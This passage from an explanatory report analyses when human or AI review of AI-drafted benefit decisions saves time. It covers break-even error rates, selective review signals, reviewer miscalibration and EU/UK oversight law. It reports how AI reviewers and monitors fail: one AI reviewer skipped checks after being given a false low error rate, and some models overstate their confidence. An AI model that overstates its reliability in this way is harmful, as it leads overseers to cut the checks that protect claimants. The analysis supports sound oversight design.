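| Checking emissions values | People recruited online | Value that breaks the counting rules | 57% for all types together | 31% |
| Correcting emergency discharge notes | 6 doctors | One invented procedure | 2% (invented statements only) | 83% |
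| Correcting speech-recognition notes | Human reviewers | Clinically significant errors | 64% | About 88% |

The three rows on emissions values are the safest to compare with each other because the same people did the same task, although each figure is based on only a few tables. The other rows don't show that doctors are worse reviewers than people recruited online. The doctors had to notice a problem in a whole message and rewrite it, while the online participants knew exactly which number to check, and half of them only had to mark it as wrong.

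Catch rates are also hard to compare without false alarm rates. A reviewer who rejects every draft catches every error, and one who catches 60% of errors with very few false alarms may be more useful than one who catches 80% but also flags half of the correct drafts.

Finally, errors were much more common in most of these studies than in the benefits office, where the rate was 5%. If the low-prevalence effect applies to text, the same reviewers would catch a smaller share of the errors in the benefits office than the table suggests. The discharge notes are the exception, but one invented splint isn't enough to tell how well people find rare errors in general.

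## Deciding whether to check, and how thoroughly

A check takes time on every draft but saves time only when the reviewer catches an error. Whether checking saves time overall depends on the error rate (q), the catch rate (s), and the time it takes to check a draft (V), repair a caught error (R), and deal with a missed error later (L).

### The break-even error rate

Without a check, errors cost qL minutes per draft on average. With a check, the average cost is

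V + q[sR + (1 − s)L]

because every draft takes V minutes to review, and each faulty one then leads either to a repair or to an escaped error. The check pays if this is less than qL, which is true when

q > V / (s(L − R))

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. In the benefits office, a full review takes 6 minutes and catches 70% of faulty drafts, a repair takes 10 minutes, and a wrong decision takes 300 minutes to undo. The break-even rate is therefore 6 / (0.7 × 290), or about 3%. The office's error rate is 4.9%, so a full review saves more time on average than it takes.

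If the catch rate were 35%, close to the 33% doctors achieved when correcting replies to patients, the break-even rate would be 6 / (0.35 × 290), or 5.9%. The six-minute check would then take more time than it saved. The table shows the staff hours for a month's 1,000 claims.

| | Reviewing | Repairing | Undoing wrong decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 245 | 245 |
| Review that catches 70% | 100 | 5.7 | 73.5 | 179.2 |
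| Review that catches 35% | 100 | 2.9 | 159.2 | 262.1 |

An office with the weaker review would save 83 hours a month by raising the catch rate to 70%, compared with 17 hours by abolishing the review. The higher catch rate would also keep 34 of the 49 faulty drafts from reaching claimants. The errors are common and time-consuming enough to justify a check, but this one catches too few of them. At a catch rate of 70%, a review would save more time than it took even if it lasted almost 10 minutes.

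For given costs, the break-even rate depends only on V/s, the time a check takes divided by the share of errors it catches. A three-minute check that catches 35% of faulty drafts has the same break-even rate as a six-minute check that catches 70%. If a review isn't worth its cost, an office can therefore try cutting steps that don't help catch errors, such as rereading standard paragraphs, before it stops reviewing. Ending the review makes sense only if no affordable check has a break-even rate below the error rate.

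The formula leaves out the errors that reviewers add to correct drafts. If caseworkers introduced errors into 1% of these drafts, undoing the extra wrong decisions would take 48 hours a month, and the review's net saving would fall from 66 hours to 18. The office should also add the time spent on false alarms to V.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factories face the same choice when parts arrive from a supplier. The statistician W. Edwards Deming showed that, under certain conditions, the cheapest policy is to inspect either every part or none. Inspecting every part is cheaper when the share of defective parts is greater than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a defective one through. The break-even formula gives the same rule if inspectors find every defect and a repair costs the same early or late, not counting the extra damage from a late discovery.

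If a benefits office chooses drafts to review at random, each review has the same expected value, so the office does best by reviewing either all of the drafts or none. If a review saves four minutes on average, reviewing 500 of 1,000 drafts saves about 33 hours and reviewing all of them saves about 67. If a review loses time on average, the office does best by reviewing none.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists some of the conditions: the factory tests the final product before it leaves, and a defective part makes the product fail that test. A benefits office has no such test. A wrong decision there may go unnoticed for years, so its cost is much harder to determine than that of a failed product.

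The rule also assumes a stable process in which every item has the same known risk. If drafts for self-employed claimants have a much higher error rate than the rest, the office should apply the rule to each group separately, which may mean checking only some of the drafts. Even where "none" is the right answer, the office needs to check a sample of drafts to notice if the error rate rises above the break-even rate.

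### How long a check should take

So far the check has had a fixed length. In practice a caseworker can spend two minutes on a draft or twelve, and the later minutes usually find less than the earlier ones. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search and uses a formula that Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

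s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ (kappa, unrelated to the measure of agreement between checkers) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. In the benefits office, a six-minute review catches 70% of faulty drafts, which gives a κ of about 5 minutes. Three minutes would then catch 45% and twelve minutes 91%.

The best stopping point is where another minute of checking saves exactly one minute of later work. After V minutes, the chance that a draft still contains an undiscovered error is q × e^(−V/κ). One more minute finds that error with a probability of about 1/κ and saves L − R. Checking should therefore continue until the share of drafts with an undiscovered error has fallen to

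q† = κ / (L − R)

The time this takes is

V* = κ × ln(q / q†)

If the error rate q is below q†, the best review time is zero. For the benefits office, q† is 5/290, or 1.7%, and the best time at an error rate of 4.9% is 5 × ln(4.9/1.7), or 5.2 minutes. The office's six-minute review is close enough that shortening it would save only about an hour a month.

| Error rate | Best checking time per draft | Errors caught per 1,000 drafts | Errors that escape per 1,000 drafts |
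|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.3 minutes | 183 | 17 |
| 10% | 8.8 minutes | 83 | 17 |
| 4.9% | 5.2 minutes | 32 | 17 |
| 2% | 0.7 minutes | 3 | 17 |
| 1% | None | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5% | None | 0 | 5 |

The best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate q, so each halving of q cuts it by 3.5 minutes, as long as some checking remains worthwhile. Within that range, a better model saves the office time but doesn't make its decisions more accurate, because caseworkers check less and the same number of errors escape. Once q falls below 1.7%, checking is no longer worthwhile, and further improvements reduce the number of errors that affect claimants.

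To reduce escaped errors before that point, the office has to lower q† itself, which it can do by making errors quicker to find. For example, it could show each figure next to the payslip it came from. If this cut κ from 5 minutes to 2.5, only 9 errors per 1,000 drafts would escape, and the best checking time would fall slightly, to 4.3 minutes.

The 1.7% threshold is lower than the 3% break-even rate for the six-minute review. At error rates between the two, the full review takes more time than it saves, but a shorter one still saves time overall because reviewers find errors fastest in the first minutes.

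### What the model assumes

Lijo assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that repaired drafts are sound, that there are no false alarms, and that the reviewer decides in advance how long to check. Relaxing the last assumption changes little. If reviewers stop as soon as they find an error, slightly fewer errors escape when the error rate is high. The shape of the search curve matters more. With two other curves Lijo tried, the logarithmic rule failed and the share of escaped errors was no longer constant.

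The formula also implies that a reviewer will find any error given enough time, which is doubtful for text. More time would hardly have helped the participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment who didn't understand the counting rules. Suppose caseworkers could not recognize 30% of the benefits office's errors because they had not heard of a change in the rules. About 15 of the 49 faulty drafts would then go uncorrected however long the review took. A model that made fewer of these errors would make decisions more accurate straight away, contrary to the table.

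The results are more reliable as general guidance than as a source of exact review times. Review time should fall as a model improves, but much more slowly than the error rate. An office that cuts review time when it adopts a better model shouldn't expect more accurate decisions.

### When reviewers have the wrong error rate

The best checking time depends on what reviewers believe about the model. Suppose they think the error rate is m times lower than it is. As long as they still check something, they spend κ × ln(m) fewer minutes on each draft and let m times as many errors through. Lijo shows that this costs

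κ(m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per draft, including the later work. The formula also covers excessive distrust, for which m is below 1. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error costs 600. Someone who underestimates a high error rate by a factor of ten appears to save 12 minutes per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall. Overestimating it by a factor of ten costs only 7 minutes. Extra checking wastes time, but it also finds some additional errors.

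Lijo's conclusion that it is better to trust a model too little than too much holds for the benefits office if caseworkers misjudge the error rate by a factor of three, but not if they misjudge it by a factor of ten. Caseworkers who thought the error rate was a third of its true value would stop checking and lose 4.0 minutes per draft, while those who thought it was three times as high would lose 2.2 minutes to unnecessary checks. With a tenfold mistake, the loss from too much distrust would rise to 7.0 minutes, but the loss from too much trust would stay at 4.0 because caseworkers would already have stopped checking. These figures leave out the harm to claimants.

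Lijo tested some of these predictions using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as an AI reviewer, a language model that checks another model's output. The drafts were short briefs with nine financial figures about three companies. In some drafts, Lijo replaced one figure with a wrong one. The reviewer could look up the figures one line at a time. It was instructed to count each lookup as a loss of 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 600, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%.

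When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of its reviews it looked up either nothing or everything. At an error rate of 2%, it usually checked nothing. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and at 10% or more it always did. This resembles Deming's rule more than the logarithmic one, although partial checks would have been useful, since a single lookup caught 32% of the wrong figures and three caught 48%.

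In another part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts were faulty, but the instructions gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when it was given the true rate, and looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. Wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the finished briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Under the time values used in the experiment, the understated rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of later work.

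The false rate affected only how much the reviewer checked. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer called the 3% rate unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment tested one AI model with explicit prices in its instructions, so it can't show how caseworkers would behave. It also couldn't test whether escaped errors stay constant, since nine lookups were enough to find every error. But it shows that an optimistic error rate can disable a review that otherwise catches every error. An office that puts a supplier's error rate into its instructions, for people or for an AI reviewer, should first measure the rate on its own drafts.

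An office also needs evidence before it stops checking. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1.7% of its drafts contain errors, the benefits office would need to check about 173 randomly chosen drafts carefully and find no errors. Lijo's drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, which was enough to show that its error rate was below the 4.5% break-even point for a full check. In a separate comparison on 20 of these briefs, the AI reviewer checked every line and corrected nothing. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

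### Two published results in the same terms

The break-even rule can also be solved for the loss from an error, measured in minutes. If a tool saves time on each task but produces more wrong answers, it is worth using only if the loss from a wrong answer is less than the minutes saved per task divided by the increase in the error rate.

Lijo applies this to a trial by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which management consultants worked with or without GPT-4. The researchers had chosen one task that looked like ordinary consulting but the model handled badly.

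| Group | Average time | Correct answers | Cost of an error at which the tool breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without GPT-4 | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% | |
| With GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% | 49 minutes |
| With GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% | 47 minutes |

The consultants with an introduction to prompting saved 11.5 minutes each, but their rate of wrong answers was 24.5 percentage points higher. The tool would have saved time overall only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes. If it took 300 minutes, as in the benefits office, correcting the additional wrong answers would take an average of about 74 minutes per consultant.

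The pattern fits the prediction that people who trust a model too much will work faster and make more errors. But consultants who judged the model's reliability correctly might also have checked little, because a wrong answer in an experiment has few consequences. The published results are consistent with both explanations.

GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on tasks from a range of professions, shows how much time a thorough review can take. On the subset that Lijo uses, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. GPT-5 produced an attempt in about 4.5 minutes. OpenAI's announcement described the leading models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that compares only the time spent producing the work. If an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing every output, the whole process can be at most

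404 / (4.5 + 109) = 3.6

times as fast as the expert alone, even if no output needs correcting. Experts preferred GPT-5's work to a human expert's in 39% of cases. If they redid all the rest from scratch, the process would be only 1.12 times as fast. Newer models need fewer corrections, but even a perfect and instant model would raise the limit only to 3.7, because the review time would stay the same.

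A review this long is also worthwhile only if missed errors have serious consequences. If 10% of outputs contained a serious error and experts caught 70% of those, a 109-minute review would save time overall only if a missed error took at least 26 hours longer to deal with than one repaired after review. However, experts took 109 minutes to grade the work, and checking only for serious errors might be quicker.

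### Uncertain figures

The benefits office doesn't know exactly how long it takes to undo a wrong decision, but it can still use the rule by working out how long it would have to take for review to be worthwhile. With an error rate of 4.9% and a catch rate of 70%, the six-minute review saves time on average if an escaped error takes more than 185 minutes to undo. Staff may not know whether the true figure is 250 or 400 minutes but still be confident that it is more than about three hours.

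The time needed to correct a wrong decision should be an average, which may be far from the typical case. Suppose nine out of ten wrong decisions take 100 minutes to correct, while the tenth leads to a tribunal hearing and takes 2,100 minutes. The average is 300 minutes. Someone who used the typical 100 minutes would get a break-even error rate of 9.5% and wrongly drop the review.

The error rate is uncertain too. The office's sample of 200 drafts gave a range of about 2.4% to 9%, which includes the break-even rate of 3%. The office should keep reviewing while it collects more data, because skipping review could waste more time than reviewing unnecessarily. Reviewing wastes about 1 minute per draft if the true rate is 2.4%, while not reviewing wastes about 12 minutes per draft if it is 9%.

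### Harm to other people

The 300 minutes include only the office's own work, so the calculation favors less checking when claimants are less able to complain. If only one in five people with a wrong decision appealed, and the office never discovered the other errors, an escaped error would take an average of 60 minutes of staff time. The break-even error rate would rise to 17%, and the office could save staff time by abolishing the review, though it would then issue 49 wrong decisions a month.

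The loss from an escaped error therefore has to include the harm to everyone affected. If the office valued the average harm to a claimant at 600 minutes of staff time, L would be 900 minutes and the break-even rate for the six-minute review would be just under 1%. In the search model, the best checking time would double to 10.8 minutes and escaped errors would fall from 17 to 6 a month.

Any value an office assigns to the harm from a wrong decision is open to dispute, but leaving it out in effect sets it to zero. The office can also calculate how much staff time it takes to prevent each wrong decision. At an error rate of 2%, the six-minute review would take more staff time than it saved, a net loss of about 139 minutes for each wrong decision prevented. A manager can then decide whether sparing someone a wrong refusal is worth a little over two hours of staff time, which is easier to discuss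 than an abstract value for harm.

### Rare catastrophic errors

Averages are much less useful for errors that are very rare and very harmful. Suppose that one draft in 100,000 contains an error that would leave someone without food or heating. For this error alone to justify the six-minute review, its harm would have to be equivalent to about 14,000 hours of staff time. The office also couldn't show that the rate was below one in 100,000 without seeing 300,000 drafts free of such errors, which would take 25 years of claims.

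The calculation also treats one disaster as equivalent to many small losses with the same total, but some harm can't be undone. In such cases, a narrow check is often better than a longer general review. If a caseworker could catch 90% of the errors that would stop someone's only income by spending ten seconds looking for them in each draft, the check would be worthwhile as long as one such error did more harm than the loss of about 310 hours. Requiring a person to confirm before any payment stops would be easy to justify, even though nobody knows the exact error rate.

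### Rights and legal minimums

Some duties don't depend on whether a check saves time. An office owes eligible claimants their benefits even when correcting a decision would cost more than the benefit is worth. Someone who loses an entitlement without any way to object has been treated unfairly, even if the office's error rate is very low. These duties set a minimum level of checking, and an office can use the break-even rule only to decide whether to check more than that.

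*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so checks can be more or less thorough, but the article sets no error rate below which oversight can end.

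Under Article 14, nobody may act on an identification from a high-risk system that identifies people remotely by their biometric features, such as their faces, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can lift it for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities. Article 14 doesn't require a person to review every output of every high-risk system.

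These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as deciding on public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems of a type already on the market by then get a grace period unless their design changes significantly.

A benefits office in the EU would probably have to follow the rules for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's examples of such systems include one that works out whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit and recommends a decision to a case handler. A tool that only summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits can be exempt, provided the case handler reviews the relevant information in the original reports. An office that relied on the summaries alone because they were rarely wrong would not meet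 that condition.

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the rules on automated decisions, and its changes have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. When such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell them about it and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. An office that abolishes its review takes on these duties, and the time they require counts against not checking.

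The Act is stricter when a decision draws on sensitive information such as health data. A significant decision of this kind can be solely automated only if the person has explicitly consented, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. An office that decides on disability benefits would have to meet one of these conditions before it could stop reviewing drafts, even if its model never made a mistake.

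The Act sets no minimum time for a review, but a very short one may not count as meaningful involvement. At an error rate of 2%, the search model's recommended review time is about 45 seconds per draft, and a caseworker would struggle to read the claimant's documents and form a view that quickly. The office might then pay for a review and still have to treat its decisions as solely automated. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance* reports that the regulator found a similar problem in recruitment, where many employers described their tools as support for human decisions although people often had no meaningful part in making them.

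The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, extended its guidance *Effective supervision* to AI in June 2026. The SRA expects "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement" for work produced with AI, and an authorised person must keep ultimate responsibility for it. The general part of the guidance lets firms match checking to risk. A supervisor may need some awareness of every file in high-risk work, while a small sample may be enough for standardised, low-risk work. The sample must include files that the supervised person did not ask the supervisor to look at.

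In one of the guidance's fictional cases, six paralegals used a template to advise clients on leases, and their supervisor looked only at the questions they brought to her. When the standard lease changed, nobody updated the template, and the firm gave wrong advice for more than five years. The paralegals did not know there was a problem, so they had no reason to ask.

The standard for checking court documents doesn't vary with risk. The regulator, the SRA, tells solicitors in its warning notice *Misuse of AI* (2026) to make sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant and has a verifiable citation. Suppose a model invents one citation in 10,000 and a solicitor needs two minutes to look one up. By the break-even rule, checking would be worthwhile only if a false citation did harm equivalent to losing more than about 330 hours of the solicitor's time. The solicitor has to check anyway,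 and can't defend a false citation by saying the tool is usually right. According to New Law Journal, the SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026.

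## Choosing which outputs a person should see

The break-even rule uses an average error rate, so it can only justify reviewing all drafts or none. An office with a signal that helps tell risky drafts from safe ones can instead use selective review, in which a person sees only the drafts that the signal marks as risky.

### Chow's rule

The theory comes from pattern recognition, where Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) studied systems that can reject a difficult item instead of classifying it. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) state the general rule that a system should reject an item if the expected loss from classifying it is greater than the loss from rejecting it. In Chow's model, the loss from rejecting is fixed. Caseworkers also miss some errors, so the benefits office should use its break-even rate as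 the threshold and review each draft with more than a 3% chance of being faulty.

This requires an accurate probability for every draft, which offices rarely have. Franc and colleagues also analysed two versions of the problem that don't assign a penalty to rejection. An office can set a maximum error rate for unreviewed drafts and review as few drafts as possible, or it can fix the number of reviews and leave as few errors as possible among the rest. As in Chow's problem, the solution to both is to rank the drafts by expected loss and review those above a threshold. An office with time for 200 reviews a month therefore only needs to rank the drafts correctly. A score that makes every draft look ten times too risky still works, as long as riskier drafts get higher scores.

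A ranking of outputs for review can be judged by plotting the errors that remain against the share of outputs reviewed. If outputs are reviewed in random order, the plot is a straight line, because reviewing half of them removes half of the errors. With a good ranking, the curve drops steeply and then flattens. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a model sorted patients' drugs into successive lines of treatment, and clinicians corrected its work. To bring the error rate down to 5%, they had to review 81.9% of patients in random order, 62.2% in order of the model's confidence, and 44.6% with the paper's own ranking method.

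*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that a draft's priority for review should depend on the impact of an error, the cost of the review and whether a reviewer can fix the problem, as well as on how likely an error is. Suppose one draft has a 10% chance of applying the wrong rule, and another has a 6% chance of misreading a payslip. Beck and colleagues measured catch rates of 31% and 77% for similar errors. At those rates, a review has a 3.1% chance of correcting the first draft and a 4.6% chance of correcting the second. If both errors do the same harm, a person should review the second draft first, even though it is less likely to contain an error.

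### Selective review in the benefits office

Suppose a signal flags 200 of the month's 1,000 drafts, and these include 80% of the 49 faulty ones, or about 39. Caseworkers review only the flagged drafts, which cuts review time from 6,000 minutes to 1,200. They catch 70% of the 39 and miss about 12. The 800 unread drafts contain another 10 faulty ones, so about 22 go undetected, compared with 15 when caseworkers review every draft.

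The 80% figure is an assumption about the signal's quality. Researchers usually measure this quality by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty output gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table converts AUROC into results for the office, assuming that the scores of faulty and correct drafts follow bell curves of equal width.

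| Drafts reviewed | AUROC of the signal | Faulty drafts among them | Errors that escape | Total staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | | 49 | 15 | 179 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 39 | 22 | 132 |
| 200 | 0.82 | 32 | 27 | 158 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 22 | 34 | 192 |
| 200 at random | 0.50 | 10 | 42 | 232 |
| None | | 0 | 49 | 245 |

With the strong signal, the office saves 47 hours a month compared with a full review, but seven more claimants get a wrong decision. A manager who looks only at staff hours will choose selective review, because the harm falls on the claimants. The office saves about 410 minutes of staff time for each additional wrong decision. If it considers preventing that harm to a claimant worth more time than that, it should review the other 800 drafts as well.

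It could also use some of the saved time to review the flagged drafts for longer. About one in five of them is faulty, and the search formula used earlier gives a best review time of about 12 minutes at that error rate, which would catch 91% of the faulty drafts reviewed. About 13 errors would then escape, fewer than with a six-minute review of everything, and the total would fall to about 113 hours. This works only if caseworkers can recognise the errors when they have more time.

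A weak signal can make selective review worse than reviewing everything. With an AUROC of 0.70, reviewing only 200 drafts takes more total staff time than reviewing every draft, because so many errors go uncaught. Reviewing half the drafts would reduce the total to about 169 hours.

### Signals from the model's own output

The program calculates a probability for every token, so the simplest measure of uncertainty to compute is the probability of the finished text. This can mislead for longer texts. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that the measure depends on length and mixes doubt about the facts with the choice between different wordings. For example, "We have refused your claim" and "your claim was unsuccessful" mean the same thing, so the probability of that meaning is split between them. Researchers therefore sample several answers, group those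 with the same meaning and measure how widely the answers spread across the groups, a quantity called semantic entropy.

For short answers, a score based on the first token may be enough to choose which outputs a person should see. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. The first-token score had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for agreement in meaning between samples and 0.70 for the models' stated confidence. The first token of a short answer often determines the rest, but this probably doesn't hold for a decision letter, which is likely to begin with "Dear" whatever the decision.

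Stated confidence is easy to obtain from any model, but it is often too high. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), nearly all of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were in its most confident group, where it stated a confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its answers across a wider range of confidence levels, and its stated confidence was closer to how often it was right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 7 percentage points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but 34 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

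A badly calibrated confidence score can still rank outputs well. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a model to estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open mathematical problems. Its average estimate was 62%, and it resolved 10%. Its estimates still ranked the problems better than chance (AUROC 0.71), though that figure is uncertain because there were only about nine successes. An office can correct such a score by measuring the actual error rate at each level of confidence. This doesn't help when a model is 98% confident in almost every draft, because the scores then can't separate the drafts.

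Disagreement between repeated samples has a similar limit. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 samples per question in each run. Agreement between samples was a weak guide to whether the majority answer was correct, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59. On the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement cases, close to the model's 52% error rate over all the science cases. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong in 36% of its high-agreement cases, compared with 20% for the less consistent Claude Sonnet 4.6. These questions were much harder than most office work, and a few of the official answers may be wrong.

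Ding also compared signals on 50 of the science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement correlated with correctness at 0.31, the model's stated confidence at 0.21, and the probability it gave to its own answer being true at 0.19. With so few questions, the differences could be due to chance.

Combining signals can help, but part of the gain may come from reviewing more cases. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), combining Claude Opus's judgment with other estimates raised the share of errors sent to a person from 68% to 87%, but it also raised the share of all cases sent from 49% to 79%. Choosing the same number of cases at random would have sent 49% and 79% of the errors, so the combination beat chance by 8 percentage points, compared with 19 for Opus alone.

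### The type of case

Some signals for choosing which outputs to review don't depend on the model's confidence. At the error rates in the benefits office's stratified sample, reviewing only the drafts for self-employed claimants, a tenth of the caseload, would cover 57% of severe errors. Caseworkers can apply this rule without any software, and it can cover errors the model is confident about. However, the rule makes self-employed people wait longer for a decision, and it stops working if the errors shift to another group.

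*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses a simulation to compare risk-model rankings with AI flags in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits must pay part of the benefit costs themselves, so many want to check more cases before they pay. A risk model can rank cases using features such as household size and income, but reviewers then have to search each case for an error. An AI reviewer could point to a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip.

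Chohlas-Wood simulated both methods using the government's records of past errors, a real risk model, and invented AI flags. The simulation assumed that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that 80% of its flags would point to real errors. It also assumed that checking a flag would take 5 minutes and correct a real error 80% of the time. Without a flag, checking one part of a case, such as earned income, would take 10 minutes and succeed half the time.

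| Method | Jurisdictions brought below 6%, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Risk scores only | 25 |
| AI flags only | 19 |
| AI flags first, then risk scores for unflagged cases | 26 |

In jurisdictions where risk scores reached the target both alone and combined with AI flags, reviews based on risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination. AI flags alone did worse in states such as Massachusetts because AI could not detect income that applicants had never reported. When the simulated AI could detect only mistakes in policy, data entry and calculation, flags alone were enough to reach the target in 14 jurisdictions.

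The combination stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied the review times, detection rates and several other assumptions, but 80% of flags pointed to real errors in every case. At that rate, reviewers spend 6.25 minutes on flags for each real error they see. If only a quarter did, they would spend 20 minutes, and much of the advantage would disappear. The simulation also didn't measure wrongful refusals or delays, so it is better evidence of costs to states than of harm to applicants.

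### What AI reviewers find

Two experiments by the same researcher suggest that 80% may be optimistic, at least for open-ended review. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were then planted in each. Claude reviewed them either in the session where it had written them or in a new session with only the finished text. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) added models from other companies as reviewers, for a total of 900 reviews.

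| Reviewer | Findings that matched a planted error | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, same session | 26% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second review in the same session | 21% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new session | 32% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29% | 38% |

Across all ten set-ups, between 65% and 79% of the findings were false alarms by this count. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because findings that correctly identified unplanned defects also counted as false. In a new session, Claude made about three unmatched findings per text. An AI reviewer that did the same with benefit decisions would flag nearly every draft, so its flags would not help choose which drafts a person should see. Sorting findings by severity would help only a little, because reviewers from other companies labelled 55% of their false alarms major or critical,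 compared with 70% of their correct findings.

A review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 43%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. An early version of *Cross-Context Review* also reported that Claude reviewed better in a new session than in the original one. That difference was no longer significant after Song excluded a run with unverifiable records, but a review in a new session still did better than a second review in the same session.

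AI reviewers raise fewer false alarms when the question is narrow. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, asked models whether logical formulas matched English sentences, and one model, Gemma, rejected only about 3% of the correct formulas. With AI guidance, people reached 90% accuracy after reviewing fewer than 20% of the items, instead of the more than 76% they had to review without it. The method also replaced formulas with the model's corrections, which explains much of the gain. In one dataset, 42.5% of the formulas were wrong, so reviewing a fifth of the dataset could not have raised accuracy to 90%.

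In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied how much an AI reviewer improves with more effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons and tests before it answers. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 code changes at low, medium and high effort. All the changes had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard.

| Model | Wrong changes accepted: low effort | Medium | High | Correct changes rejected at high effort | Cost per review at high effort |
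|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

More effort helped, but even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong changes. Some of those may have been acceptable, because for 32 of the 55 the stricter tests may require more than the task did. If Opus at high effort did equally well on benefit decisions, it would flag about 81 drafts a month, 27 of them faulty. The flags would be useful for ordering the reviews, but the model would still pass 22 faulty drafts as sound.

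### What conformal risk control guarantees

Conformal risk control is a way to choose the threshold for review so that errors stay below a target on average. It needs a calibration sample, a set of drafts that people have already checked. Each draft counts as a loss of 1 if it is faulty and would go out unreviewed, and 0 otherwise. With n drafts in the sample and a target α, the office reviews as few as it can while keeping

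(faulty unreviewed drafts in the sample + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

For a target of 1% and a sample of 1,000 drafts, the threshold may leave at most nine faulty drafts unreviewed. With 200 drafts, it may leave only one. With fewer than 99, no threshold qualifies and the office has to review everything.

The guarantee holds even if the signal is poor or badly calibrated, since a poor signal only leads to more reviews. But it covers only the drafts that nobody reviews, so it doesn't count errors that caseworkers miss during review. It also holds only on average over many possible calibration samples. As *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out, the threshold from a single sample can produce an error rate above the target.

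The proof requires that reviewing more drafts never increases the loss. The number of faulty drafts left unreviewed meets this condition, but the percentage of unreviewed drafts that are faulty may not, because it rises when the office sends a sound draft to review. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to losses that don't meet the condition.

No choice of threshold can avoid a minimum amount of review. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that if a model's error rate is μ and the target for unreviewed outputs is α, at least

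(μ − α) / (1 − α)

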